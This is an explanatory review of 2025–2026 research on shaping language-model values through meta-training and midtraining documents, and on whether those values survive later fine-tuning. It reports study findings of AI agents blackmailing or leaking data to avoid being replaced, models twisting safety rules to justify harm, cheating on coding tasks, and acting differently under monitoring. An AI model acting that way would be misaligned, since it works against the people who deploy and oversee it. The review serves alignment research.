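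The differences were harder to remove on handwritten characters. Each network had to sort characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each:

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained, 1 step | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Plain feed-forward network | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
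| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Meta-training brought the transformer close in accuracy to the convolutional network, whose architecture suits images. But meta-training only on ancient alphabets reduced the transformer's accuracy on new alphabets far more than the convolutional network's. The convolutional network's useful bias comes partly from its architecture, so the network depends less on the choice of simulated tasks.

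A meta-trained bias can also do harm. In another experiment, Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks on remainders after division by 1 to 20 and tested them on 21 to 40. One LSTM had an error of 0.018 on the familiar divisors and 113 on the new ones, even though its 100 training examples covered every number in the range. The same architecture with random starting weights reached an error of 22 after ten steps. The meta-trained networks' predictions resembled curves from meta-training, even though the examples clearly showed a different curve. A bias this strong may suit a developer who wants to steer a model, but not a user who wants to teach it something new. The meta-trained networks took only one step, so the experiment does not show how long the bias would last.

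A developer can reverse the procedure to find out which bias a network already has. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023) train a second network to find functions that the first network generalises well from about 30 examples.

### Making a gradient step act like a prompt

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in the usual training pipeline, the results of later phases do not influence the weights from earlier ones. Language models normally learn much less from a fine-tuning step on a passage than from the same passage in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to make a fine-tuning step work like a prompt by letting later results influence the earlier weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

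A fixed copy of the original model acts as the teacher. It receives a passage and a question, and writes an answer by always choosing the most probable token. The student takes one gradient step on predicting the passage, and then receives the question alone. The outer loop adjusts the student's starting weights θ to minimise

KL( P_teacher(answer | passage, question) ‖ P_θ′(answer | question) ) + λL_LM(θ)

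where θ′ = θ − η∇L_passage(θ). KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it compares the two models token by token along the teacher's answer. The last term is the general language-modelling loss mentioned earlier. This method needs no correct answers, because the teacher supplies the targets. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on correct answers and got very similar results. Before meta-training, they fine-tuned the model briefly on each dataset so that learning the format would not count as an improvement.

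The table shows accuracy for the version trained on correct answers. SQuAD consists of questions about short passages, and the WikiText task is to continue an encyclopedia text.

| Method | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning step | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Step after meta-training all weights | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| Step after a rank-one meta-training change | 59.4% | 37.5% |
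| Step on an ordinary low-rank adapter | 45.1% | 32.2% |
| Step on a meta-trained low-rank adapter | 72.0% | 38.3% |

Meta-training all the weights closed 28 per cent of the gap between plain fine-tuning and prompting on SQuAD, and 58 per cent on WikiText. The meta-trained adapter closed 61 per cent on SQuAD and 66 per cent on WikiText. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adapter did well on SQuAD because limiting the update to a few directions reduces overfitting when data are scarce. *Know Where You're Going* (2022) had already used a modified MAML to prepare a pretrained model for this kind of lightweight fine-tuning, and reports gains of up to 1.7 points in recognising names across languages.

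In the rank-one experiment, the outer loop could change each weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row, while later fine-tuning could still change everything. This worked as well as meta-training without the restriction, so a very simple change to a model's starting weights may be enough to improve how it learns.

The team also tested the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models trained on "A is B" to fail when asked who or what B is. They fine-tuned the model on invented sentences such as "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars" and asked it to complete "The first person to walk on Mars is". Meta-training improved accuracy substantially, though not to the very high level the model reached when the training sentence put the description before the name. Meta-training changed what the model inferred from a sentence, as well as how well it remembered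 the wording.

Zhang and colleagues compared the meta-trained model's SQuAD answers before and after the update to check whether it had simply become better at guessing. On new questions, 12.8 per cent of answers became correct only with the update, while another 3.6 per cent were newly correct even without it. On the training questions, 34.7 per cent became correct only with the update, a sign of heavy overfitting. A meta-trained model can evidently also be fragile when an update is unhelpful. Updating on an irrelevant passage lowered SQuAD accuracy to 29.7 per cent, below the 35.2 per cent the original model scored with no passage, and brought WikiText accuracy close to zero.

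The benefit also faded when the model had to absorb several passages. With 16, the model meta-trained on single passages scored 39.6 per cent, below the original model's 42.6. Meta-training on groups of 16 raised the score to 46.6 per cent, still far below the result for one passage.

The new way of learning also did not carry over to other data. After meta-training on WikiText and ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD's format, a training step on a SQuAD passage gave a score of 47.8 per cent, almost the same as without meta-training. The WikiText score fell from 37.2 to 34.8 per cent during that fine-tuning, so about 70 per cent of the original gain survived. Zhang and colleagues had limited computing resources, and expect meta-training on larger and more varied datasets to generalise better.

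### Larger models and longer updates

In *Retrievable Gradients*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights. They add a low-rank adapter and meta-train its starting weights and step sizes so that a gradient step on a document helps the model answer questions about it. They then compute and store one gradient for every document in a collection. When a question arrives, the system finds three relevant documents, applies the sum of their gradients to the adapter, and undoes this update after answering. The updates therefore never accumulate, which avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues had with many passages.

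Without meta-training, the stored gradients made every model perform worse than using no documents. With it, the largest model, which has eight billion weights, averaged 64.4 per cent over nine benchmarks, up from 50.3 for the original. Part of that increase came from practice at answering questions, since ordinary fine-tuning on question answering reached 58.8. The remaining 5.6 points are a fairer estimate of what the document updates contributed. The corresponding gains were larger for the smallest model (7.9 points) and the middle one (8.5 points).

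Meta-training again transferred poorly to a new field. Su and colleagues took the three-billion-weight model they had meta-trained on general knowledge and gave it medical documents. It scored 45.5 per cent on medical questions, while the original model scored 59.7 per cent without any documents. Further meta-training on medical data raised the score to 61.7 per cent, but the developer needed labelled questions from the right field in advance.

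The inner loop can also be longer. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that keeps training on a long text as it reads, taking one gradient step for about every thousand tokens. They meta-trained it throughout pretraining on texts of about 8,000 tokens, then in a shorter stage on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, where the inner loop reached about 128 steps. The largest model had three billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens.

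Training on the text while reading it helped a small test network without attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens) only slightly when the network started from ordinary weights. When it started from meta-trained weights, it nearly matched a network with full attention. The three-billion-weight model predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer with full attention at every length tested. But it could rarely repeat an exact string hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, because the updates preserved what helped to predict the text and lost arbitrary details. It succeeded 3 to 6 per cent of the time on three such tests, against 64 to 99 per cent with full attention.

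Meta-training was 3.4 times slower than ordinary training on texts of 8,000 tokens, but a large developer could afford the extra computing time. However, Tandon and colleagues updated only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network, and found that updating the attention layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Someone who fine-tunes a published model may change every layer, including the attention layers.

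### From facts to values

These language-model experiments score how well a model knows facts or predicts text, and Su and colleagues list other abilities, such as using tools, as future work. Applying this method to values would require a different outer score, such as how honestly a copy of the model answers unrelated questions after it is fine-tuned on a customer's ambiguous data.

Zhang and colleagues' method suggests one way to obtain that score. The teacher could be the original model with a prompt explaining which lesson to draw from the data, and the student would have to draw the same lesson from fine-tuning alone. The failures to transfer from WikiText to SQuAD and from general knowledge to medicine are a bad sign for a developer who cannot predict the customer's data.

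In all three language-model experiments, the researchers also ran the later updates themselves, using learning rates they had chosen or learned during meta-training. None of the experiments tested updates that used a customer's own settings.

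## Using midtraining documents to decide what fine-tuning teaches

Midtraining takes less compute than meta-training because it does not simulate any fine-tunes. The developer prepares documents that explain what the later demonstrations should teach and trains the base model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. That loss measures only how well the model predicts the documents, so it does not show how a later fine-tune will turn out. Several groups tested midtraining's effect on later fine-tuning in 2026, with mixed results.

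### From a specification to a trained model

Some AI companies publish a specification of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The standard way to teach a specification is to fine-tune on conversations in which the assistant follows it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage before this. The whole procedure has four steps:

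1. Write the specification, including the reasons for the behaviour it asks for.
2. Use a language model to generate many different documents that discuss it.
3. Train the base model on these documents.
4. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the behaviour.

Most of the work is in the second step. For *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) crossed 36 subject areas with 68 document types, such as incident reports, contracts and newspaper articles. One language model planned each document. Another, from a pool of four, wrote it, criticised its own draft and rewrote it. A judge model then rejected documents that misstated the rules or read unnaturally, and kept about 81 per cent. During midtraining, the researchers mixed the documents with an equal amount of general text.

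### Two lessons from the same cheese preferences

Suppose a model trains on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. These conversations don't show whether the assistant likes affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explains cheese preferences by affordability and another that explains them by a liking for American culture. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations did not cover. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies that were midtrained but not fine-tuned on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

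This last comparison matters because documents that praise affordability could make a model favour affordable things whatever the fine-tuning data. Baines and colleagues therefore looked for an effect beyond simple addition. If T is the strength of the value, they require

T(both) − T(documents only) − T(cheese only) + T(neither) > 0

For example, suppose T is 0.3 with neither the documents nor the cheese conversations, 0.5 with only the documents, and 0.4 with only the conversations. If T were 0.6 with both, the expression would be zero, meaning the documents did not change what the cheese conversations taught.

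They repeated the experiment on six models with both values. The expression was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. On Llama it was +0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability. The repeat was approximate because Li and colleagues had not released all their data and scoring code. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, the results suggest the steering effect is real but unreliable in models of this size.

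### An agent that may lose its job

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In tests of agentic misalignment, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short exchanges of one question and one answer, very unlike the tests.

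The table shows how often two open-weight models with 32 billion weights took a harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row imitates the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its specification. Baines and colleagues reran the tests on the released models and got similar figures for the bottom row, 3 and 11 per cent. Midtraining followed by demonstrations without reasoning also beat demonstrations with reasoning but no midtraining. This could help developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble and would rather not train on it directly.

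Midtraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues fixed midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Without midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations for comparable results. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many when the demonstrations contained no reasoning and 10 times as many when they did. With enough reasoning demonstrations, however, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment even without midtraining. The test could not distinguish the two methods at that point, so it does not show whether midtraining would still help a developer who has plenty of good demonstrations.

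### What explanations add to rules

A specification can list rules or explain the values behind them. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another added explanations, and a third added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the second. Both additions reduced agentic misalignment.

The clearest difference was in how often the models twisted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

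Demonstrations also work better when they include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misalignment on similar tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

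### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about its constitution before fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues think this works because a model whose safety training does not cover a situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, and pretraining text contains many stories about AI systems that turn on people. In their experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. The later fine-tuning used general conversations and did not target blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues report that combining principles with demonstrations works best, as Li and colleagues also found.

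They also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Training on the original documents led to better recall of the constitution than training on the conversations.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used midtraining and demonstrations to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of positive traits. It tested the model in four situations unlike the training data:

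- a therapy session with a client who has escalating delusions
- a task that rewards breaking constraints
- the agentic misalignment test
- a five-turn conversation with another model that tries to provoke a lapse

Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved behaviour in all four. Midtraining helped in most of them, often on top of the gain from demonstrations.

For many weeks, midtraining gave no positive results and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team suspects that its first documents, written from a short list of traits, forced those traits into situations where they did not belong. A model trained on too many examples of a trait, even in suitable situations, may learn to show it everywhere. The best documents came from a fuller description that also covered how to weigh the traits against each other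 and when not to follow them. Starting from a pretrained model, before any chat training, also seemed to help. The team did not test most of these changes separately.

### The Charter and the Coin

Baines and colleagues designed their main experiment so that pretraining would give the model as little help as possible. In an invented seaport, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. It could follow either of two rules:

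- Charter: choose among crews that have enough skill, any required specialty and fewer than three runs this week. Give the run to the crew with the fewest runs this year, and settle ties by days since the last run, then deferrals this quarter, then registry rank. Price plays no part.
- Coin: choose the crew with the lowest total price.

Training had three stages. First, the whole model trained on general text mixed with documents about clerks who follow one of the rules, while a control model trained on general text alone. Second, the models learned to follow instructions from 100 million tokens of ordinary conversations. Third, a low-rank adapter trained on 8,192 crew assignments, each with an answer but no explanation. In ambiguous assignments, both rules pick the same crew.

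The models were Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air with 110 billion. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect from midtraining at any dose. Below, "the Charter model" and "the Coin model" mean models midtrained on documents about the Charter rule and the Coin rule, respectively.

After fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments alone, the Charter version of GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter in 90 per cent of cases where the rules disagreed. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the rules disagree and the answer follows Coin. The model now followed the Charter in only 13 per cent of cases. The smaller models behaved similarly:

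| Model and midtraining tokens | Charter model, ambiguous data | Control, ambiguous data | Charter model, 2% Coin data | Control, 2% Coin data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |

More midtraining barely helped. After midtraining on a billion tokens of Charter documents and then the same fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air still followed the Charter only 17 per cent of the time.

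Ninety-eight per cent of the examples fit both rules and so gave no evidence about which one to follow. The other 2 per cent all favoured Coin, and they determined which rule the model learned, much as the second example did in the two-weight model. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture with 80 per cent ambiguous examples, 10 per cent that followed the Charter and 10 per cent that followed Coin. This too removed most of the benefit of midtraining.

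The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The data has 164 examples of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so the total should be between 49,000 and 197,000. The 45,000 figure falls below that range. The other two may describe the same examples, since 80,000 works out to about 490 tokens per example, and 180,000 to about 550 if it counts both passes through the data. The number of examples is safer to quote than any of the token counts. In any case, the loss covered only the answers, which make up about 2 per cent of the text, so a few thousand answer tokens were enough to override 190 million tokens of documents (four passes over about 47.5 million).

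The Coin model was more resistant to change in the reverse case. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the Coin version of GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. With 164 Charter examples in the data, this fell to 46 per cent, while its choice of the Charter's crew rose to 38 per cent. The main text describes a reversal in both directions, but this model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's. The control chose the cheapest crew only 9 per cent of the time after the same fine-tuning. The Coin version of the 27-billion-weight Gemma did switch, choosing the Charter's crew 78 per cent of the time.

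### Rules that appear only in documents

Developers mainly want midtraining to guide models in situations that the demonstrations leave out. To test whether it does, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that all followed the Charter, but in which only five of its seven clauses ever decided the answer. The other two, the weekly limit and the deferral count, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

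Every model, including the controls, learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. In cases that depended on one of the two undemonstrated clauses, midtraining on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 19 to 53 per cent and the larger Gemma's from 26 to 37 per cent. Even after midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air got almost half of these cases wrong, and Gemma got most of them wrong.

Some of that improvement came from worked cases in the documents. About half of the Charter documents included a specific case and named the right crew. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. They also removed the worked cases for all seven clauses from the smaller Gemma's documents. After ambiguous fine-tuning, that model followed the Charter 37 per cent of the time, compared with 65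 per cent with the worked cases and 22 per cent for the control.

A second experiment used an invented programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends in a double semicolon. After fine-tuning, the models used rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate less often than before. After midtraining on 200 million tokens, GLM-4.5-Air used four of these rules in 75 per cent of the test problems that called for them. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples that demonstrated four other rules, it used the first four in 50 per cent. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, midtrained on fewer documents, dropped from 48 to 9 per cent.

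### Reinforcement learning and chat answers

Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason before answering for reinforcement learning, so they added the weight changes from midtraining a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model to Google's finished chat version. With supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, the Charter model followed the Charter more often than the control did, by 34 points in the main text and 20 in the full results table. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

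Allowing the model to reason did not solve the problem. With reasoning, the Charter model had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, but that advantage shrank slightly during training. The model often reasoned with ideas from the Charter, sometimes using exact phrases from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The starting model may partly explain this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to what the model already does. Before any fine-tuning on assignments, this Charter model chose the cheapest crew 32 per cent of the time and the Charter's crew 26 per cent. GLM-4.5-Air, which Baines and colleagues did not train with reinforcement learning, chose the Charter's crew 33 per cent of the time and the cheapest crew 14 per cent.

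Chat questions did not reveal which models had changed. Baines and colleagues compared the Charter version of GLM-4.5-Air after ambiguous fine-tuning with the version that had also been trained on 164 Coin examples. The two behaved very differently on the actual task, but they recalled the clauses equally well and were about equally likely to recite them when asked how they would choose a crew. They also gave similar answers to general questions that set a rule against profit, such as whether to honour a fairness policy when another supplier is cheaper.

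### Comparing the two papers

Both papers find that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. They disagree mainly about the effect of fine-tuning examples that oppose the specification. Baines and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found midtraining robust to such examples. But the midtrained Qwen2.5 in that experiment was at about 50 per cent misalignment before it saw any of them, so it had little room to get worse. That starting point is also well above the 5 per cent given as the headline result for the same training.

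Baines and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from the released parts. When no examples opposed the specification, their midtrained Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 6 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 31 per cent when 2 per cent of examples did, and to 67 per cent, the original model's rate, when 20 per cent did. Without midtraining, the rate was already 65 per cent with 2 per cent opposing examples. Qwen3 was less sensitive to opposing examples and returned to its original rate only when they made up 80 per cent of the total.

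In the Qwen experiment, midtraining still gave substantial protection when 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples opposed the specification, a share that almost erased its effect in the Charter model. A likely reason is that the other 98 per cent of the Qwen examples followed the specification and so counteracted the opposing ones, while in the Charter experiment the other examples were neutral.

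The content also differed. Li and colleagues taught and explained values that have many connections to ordinary text. The Charter is an arbitrary procedure, and the instructions for generating its documents gave no reason for individual clauses beyond the clerk's duty to apply the Charter exactly. The Charter tests also require more precision, because the model has to apply the right clause to a table of numbers, whereas an agent can refrain from blackmail for many reasons. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time. Most of the results from Baines and colleagues come from single training runs, though the collapse after 2 per cent Coin data appears in all three larger Charter models.

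### Handling ambiguous and conflicting data

A developer who controls the fine-tuning data should first try to remove the ambiguity. The full results from Baines and colleagues make it possible to compare midtraining with the simpler remedy of adding 164 examples in which the rules disagree and the answer follows the Charter. The remaining examples are ambiguous in every column:

| Model | Neither | Charter documents | 164 clear examples | Both |
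|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 65% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 85% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 77% | 92% |

The clear examples did about as well as 50 to 190 million tokens of documents, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and using both did best. Adding a short phrase about the Charter to each answer in ambiguous data had no strong effect. Demonstrations need to show a choice that a model with the unwanted motive would not make, or explain the choice properly, as in the transcripts from Kutasov and colleagues.

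Midtraining documents are more useful when a behaviour is too dangerous or too rare to demonstrate in fine-tuning. They should contain worked cases as well as principles, and the developer should expect only partial success.

It is worth searching for conflicting examples even when they are rare, since a few can decide the outcome. Deleting them may not be enough. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. For two unwanted traits in Gemini, blackmail and confusion about the date, they found small sets of prompts where deleting the examples left the trait in place, but replacing the answers with ones from a different model removed it. So a developer who finds bad examples should try replacing the answers before dropping the prompts.

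A single fine-tuning example can teach both good and bad lessons, such as when it gives dangerous medical advice in fluent German. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the German but not the dangerous advice. Their midtraining documents introduced an invented token and described AI systems that misbehave only in contexts marked by it. They put the token in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) during fine-tuning on the bad advice, then tested the model without the token.

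On a model with 120 billion weights, this reduced dangerous advice from 49 to 21 per cent and misalignment on broader tests from 41 to 17 per cent, while the model still learned the writing styles. But the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights. Prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning also brought back some of the bad behaviour.

Inoculation prompting did better than the invented token and needs no midtraining. The system prompt explicitly asks for harmful advice during fine-tuning, and the developer removes the request afterwards. This method led to less dangerous advice and about the same broader misalignment, and it transferred the writing styles better. A developer with mixed data should therefore try it first.

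A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot apply these remedies to a customer's data. If the Charter results are typical, a customer could accidentally undo the developer's midtraining by fine-tuning on data that contains a few hundred profitable but unfair decisions among thousands of neutral ones.

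## Whether dispositions survive later training

The Charter rule collapsed when the fine-tuning data contained examples that broke it. Most later training contains no such examples, so a disposition that 164 hostile examples can destroy might still survive a long course in algebra. Researchers have tested persistence against three kinds of later training:

- Unrelated fine-tuning teaches something else, such as mathematics.
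- Ordinary safety and helpfulness training turns a base model into an assistant. It pushes in roughly the same direction as a good disposition, but may not cover the situations where that disposition matters most.
- Opposing training demonstrates or rewards the reverse of the disposition.

Every test needs a control model that receives the same later training without the earlier shaping. The gap between the two models can close because the shaped model loses the disposition or because the control acquires it. In the second case, the shaping was unnecessary because later training produces the disposition without it, but the closed gap doesn't show that the shaping was fragile.

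### What a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model comes to behave the way its pretraining data portray AI systems. They trained four 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Only the material about AI differed. One model trained on the ordinary text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories. One model's documents showed AI systems giving in to a temptation to misbehave, and the other's showed them resisting it.

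The test consists of 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model can make its successor loyal to the developers' specification or to its own values. Tice and colleagues wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

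| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The low figure on questions without matching documents shows that the model had learned more than a list of answers, although those questions have the same format as the others and cover similar subjects.

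All four models then went through the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. With a system prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time on the matching questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained with ordinary text.

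The post-training data included 150,000 safety conversations, but most concerned misuse and toxic language, while the test questions concern deception and the pursuit of power. The post-training was therefore closer to fine-tuning unrelated to the disposition being tested. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model trained on aligned documents became slightly worse during post-training. The model trained on misaligned documents ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, so its bad disposition did not last. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

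The documents also worked when added late. After post-training, a model trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining and midtraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 15.2 per cent for a model trained on them only in an extra stage at the very end, which made up 1 per cent of its training and used about a tenth as many document tokens. The two-point difference means little, because each full run took about 20,000 GPU hours and Tice and colleagues did not have the budget to repeat runs with different random seeds. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing base model.

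### Reasoning training and realistic tests

Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to work as agents, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addresses both limitations with a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

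On the multiple-choice questions, the three models still finished in the expected order, though the differences were smaller and the scores much higher than Tice and colleagues found. But on most of seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on no extra documents. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being but worse on blackmail. On tests of agents, including coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

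OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. But scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, so the gap may have closed partly because the control improved. The documents may also have had little influence on chat and agent behaviour even before reasoning training. OpenAI also raises the possibility that documents about alignment make the subject more prominent to a model whether the AI systems in them behave well or badly. It adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

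### Documents about a constitution

Another group got more lasting results by using documents about values instead of stories about particular temptations. They midtrained Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion weights, on an even mix of general text and synthetic documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution. They midtrained a control model on general text alone. They tested both models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

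The models trained on constitutional documents blackmailed less often than the control in all three measurements, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. This gap stayed about the same even though supervised fine-tuning made every model more likely to blackmail. The models trained on constitutional documents also continued to do better on general safety questions.

After supervised fine-tuning, these models lost other advantages they had at first in withstanding two turns of pressure, resolving conflicts between values, and giving the same answers whether or not the prompt mentioned monitoring. The researchers suggest that midtraining has a more lasting effect on default behaviour than on behaviour under pressure. The blackmail result fits this explanation poorly, because that test also puts the model under pressure. The experiment had no control that received the same content during fine-tuning,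 so it does not show that midtraining was the best stage to introduce that content.

Kutasov and colleagues followed four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had trained on constitutional documents and then on conversations that were generic, about harmlessness, or about the model's own values. The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which gave the generic version a good chance to catch up. But the versions that started better aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the same methods would protect a model from reinforcement learning that rewards cheating.

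### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose a value that ordinary safety training hardly touches. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chat model, on about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with concern for animals. A comparison model trained on questions and compassionate answers. Both then received conventional instruction data with no particular connection to animals. The scores come from 26 questions about animal welfare, graded by a language model:

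| Conventional examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model's score fell 29 points over the first 2,500 examples. After that it rose slightly, and the remaining gap closed because the comparison model improved faster. The comparison was uneven because the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens for the model to learn from.

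Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they added documents to a finished chat model. But in a separate experiment they started from the base model, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced compassion. The amount of data is a more likely reason. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, a hundredth of the smallest amount in Tice and colleagues' timing experiment. In the experiment that started from the base model, reinforcement learning that rewarded general helpfulness did not reduce compassion. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

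### Data that only looks unrelated

It is hard to predict from the fine-tuning data whether a disposition will change. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 213 fine-tuned versions of two chat models with the originals. Fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful made the models riskier on average in many categories, but safer on copyright.

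*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports larger shifts. Every training example showed good behaviour in its own context, so a customer who checked each one separately would find no problem. But the models carried that behaviour into contexts where it was wrong. Depending on the model, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent on gender equality, and from at most 2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent on privacy.

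### Rewarding the opposite behaviour

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach a constitution with five rules to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then applied further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for breaking one of the rules. One experiment rewarded answers to disguised harmful requests, and another rewarded cheating on coding tasks.

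Halfway through the training on harmful requests, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the disguised requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some other prompts, the rate rose more slowly but still reached 65 per cent. The delay was about as long for a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so that rule did not cause it.

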